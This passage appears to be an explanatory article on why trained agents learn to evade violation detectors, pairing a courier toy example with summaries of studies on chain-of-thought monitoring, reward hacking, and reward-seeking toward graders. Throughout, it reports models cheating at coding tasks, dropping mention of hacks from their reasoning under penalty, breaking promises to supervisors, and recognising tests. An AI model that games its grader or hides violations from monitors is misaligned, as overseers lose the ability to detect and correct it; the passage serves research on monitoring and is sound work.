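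Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives designers another way to detect violations. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, tested this on coding agents that cheated ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). According to the summary in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised agents during training for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the agents cheated less often, but they still cheated and no longer mentioned it in their reasoning.

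Google made a similar observation by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). During training, wording related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

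A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while conduct was getting worse. If hacks rose in line with the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty reduced such wording. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts.

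Giving a grader access to a model's reasoning during training doesn't always have a visible effect. Graders had access to the reasoning of some recent OpenAI models, but OpenAI concluded that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. The damage probably depends on how often the reasoning changes the grader's score.

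The Google result matters most for game agents that are language models. A deep Q-network writes no reasoning that could be penalised, but it can still have an incentive to hide violations if it sends any kind of report. Suppose couriers can log their own trespasses and lose 10 points for each one they log. Crossing and logging it earns 20 − 10 = 10 points, while crossing without logging it earns 20. Training would stop the logging before it stopped the trespasses. Google's run involved neither a game nor several agents, so we can't use its percentages to predict how quickly this would happen.

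### Siding with the grader

An agent that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its designer intends, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models had learned about the grader and observed whether their behaviour changed accordingly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

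The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents had to mention both parties because a model trained only on the grader's preference may attribute it to everyone else. The researchers didn't put the claims in the prompt because a model might treat them as false or as signs of a test.

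They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. It broke the promise this often:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
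|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the more informative result is that it did so only 9% of the time when the documents said that the grader wanted honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The model would have done well on an ordinary honesty test with a grader known to reward honesty.

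A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions followed the grader more, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

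To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but in three of the four main ones it measured the user-pleasing version as leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version. They also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat made it much more responsive to the grader. On one style preference, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

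Reinforcement learning may matter less in other models. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini to earlier stages of training, when the model learns from text and example answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes. If they all take place in the couriers' town, a habit of avoiding the garden is useful in every one. If they are spread evenly over 100 games with different norms, the habit is useful in only 10 episodes, while a tendency to do whatever the detector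 accepts is useful in all 1,000.

This is a problem for designers because varied training is also a common remedy for agents that learn narrow habits. A general tendency to respect norms would be just as useful in all 1,000 episodes, so variety alone doesn't favour following the detectors over respecting the norms. The detectors' mistakes favour following the detectors, because only an agent that does so gains from them.

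### Testing with a different judge

One remedy is to train the courier with one judge and test it with another. If the second judge also misses 10% of violations, but independently of the first, it catches 90% of the trespasses that the courier has learned to get past the first. However, two judges trained on similar data share many errors, and if the second misses half of what the first misses, it catches only half of those trespasses.

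A test judge also loses its value if the designer keeps retraining until an agent passes, because using the judge to select an agent is a slow form of training. Suppose every new courier has a trespassing habit, and the test judge misses each habit with probability 0.1. The designer trains ten couriers on average to get one that passes, and that courier trespasses like the others.

Using a larger judge doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation either. In one setting, *Correlated Proxies* trained language models with a small reward model as the judge and used a larger one to stand in for the intended reward. Training on the small judge alone lowered the score given by the larger judge from 16.37 to 9.16. The researchers didn't train a language model on the larger judge for comparison, because they had found that it could also be exploited with enough training.

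### Switching the penalty off

Another remedy is to test the agent without the penalty, as Singh and colleagues did in Craftax. This allows a fair comparison of trained agents, but an agent can't react to a change that it can't observe. The two couriers from the start would behave as follows:

| Test | Courier that always complies | Courier that crosses at night |
|---|---|---|
| By day, penalty on | Street | Street |
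| By day, penalty off, nothing else changed | Street | Street |
| At night, with a hidden recorder | Street | Garden |

Only the last test distinguishes them, because it changes something the courier can observe while a second recorder keeps an accurate count. The designer has to guess which cue the courier responds to. If the courier had learned to respond to the camera's direction instead of the time of day, a night test with the camera still facing the gate might have revealed nothing.

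An agent's behaviour may also change for reasons unrelated to monitoring. A courier trained only by day may get lost at night and wander onto the lawn. A fair test would also count trespasses under an equally unfamiliar condition that doesn't affect the camera, such as heavy rain by day, and compare the two counts.

Compliance is also harder to measure in capable language models because they may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and gave the user's preferred answer. Training the model on documents that change its beliefs avoids some of this, but measuring coding style alone took 36 fine-tuned copies for each version of o3. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested.

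Designers can also use hidden recorders in training. If a recorder catches a tenth of the night crossings, and the courier can't tell which, a penalty above 50 points is again enough to deter them. But a beginner that strays into the garden by day would also lose more than 50 points each time, unless the designer applies the higher penalty only at night.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

Designers can also avoid penalising what a model writes about its conduct, so that its reasoning remains useful as evidence, but this is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident.

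The pressure can also be indirect. A designer might read the reasoning only to find violations and then penalise the violations themselves. The model would still lose points only for hacks that it wrote about, so training would favour leaving them out of the reasoning, just as a direct penalty does. To avoid this, the designer has to use what the reasoning reveals for other purposes, such as repairing the detector or stopping the run.

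Penalties for moving away from a base policy can also make compliance harder to measure. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat at coding tasks. When training included a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty probably applied to the reasoning as well as the solution, and so favoured text that resembled the original model's.

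Even without any such pressure, a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A courier's written plan to cross the garden is therefore good evidence of a violation, but a plan that mentions only the street is much weaker evidence of compliance.
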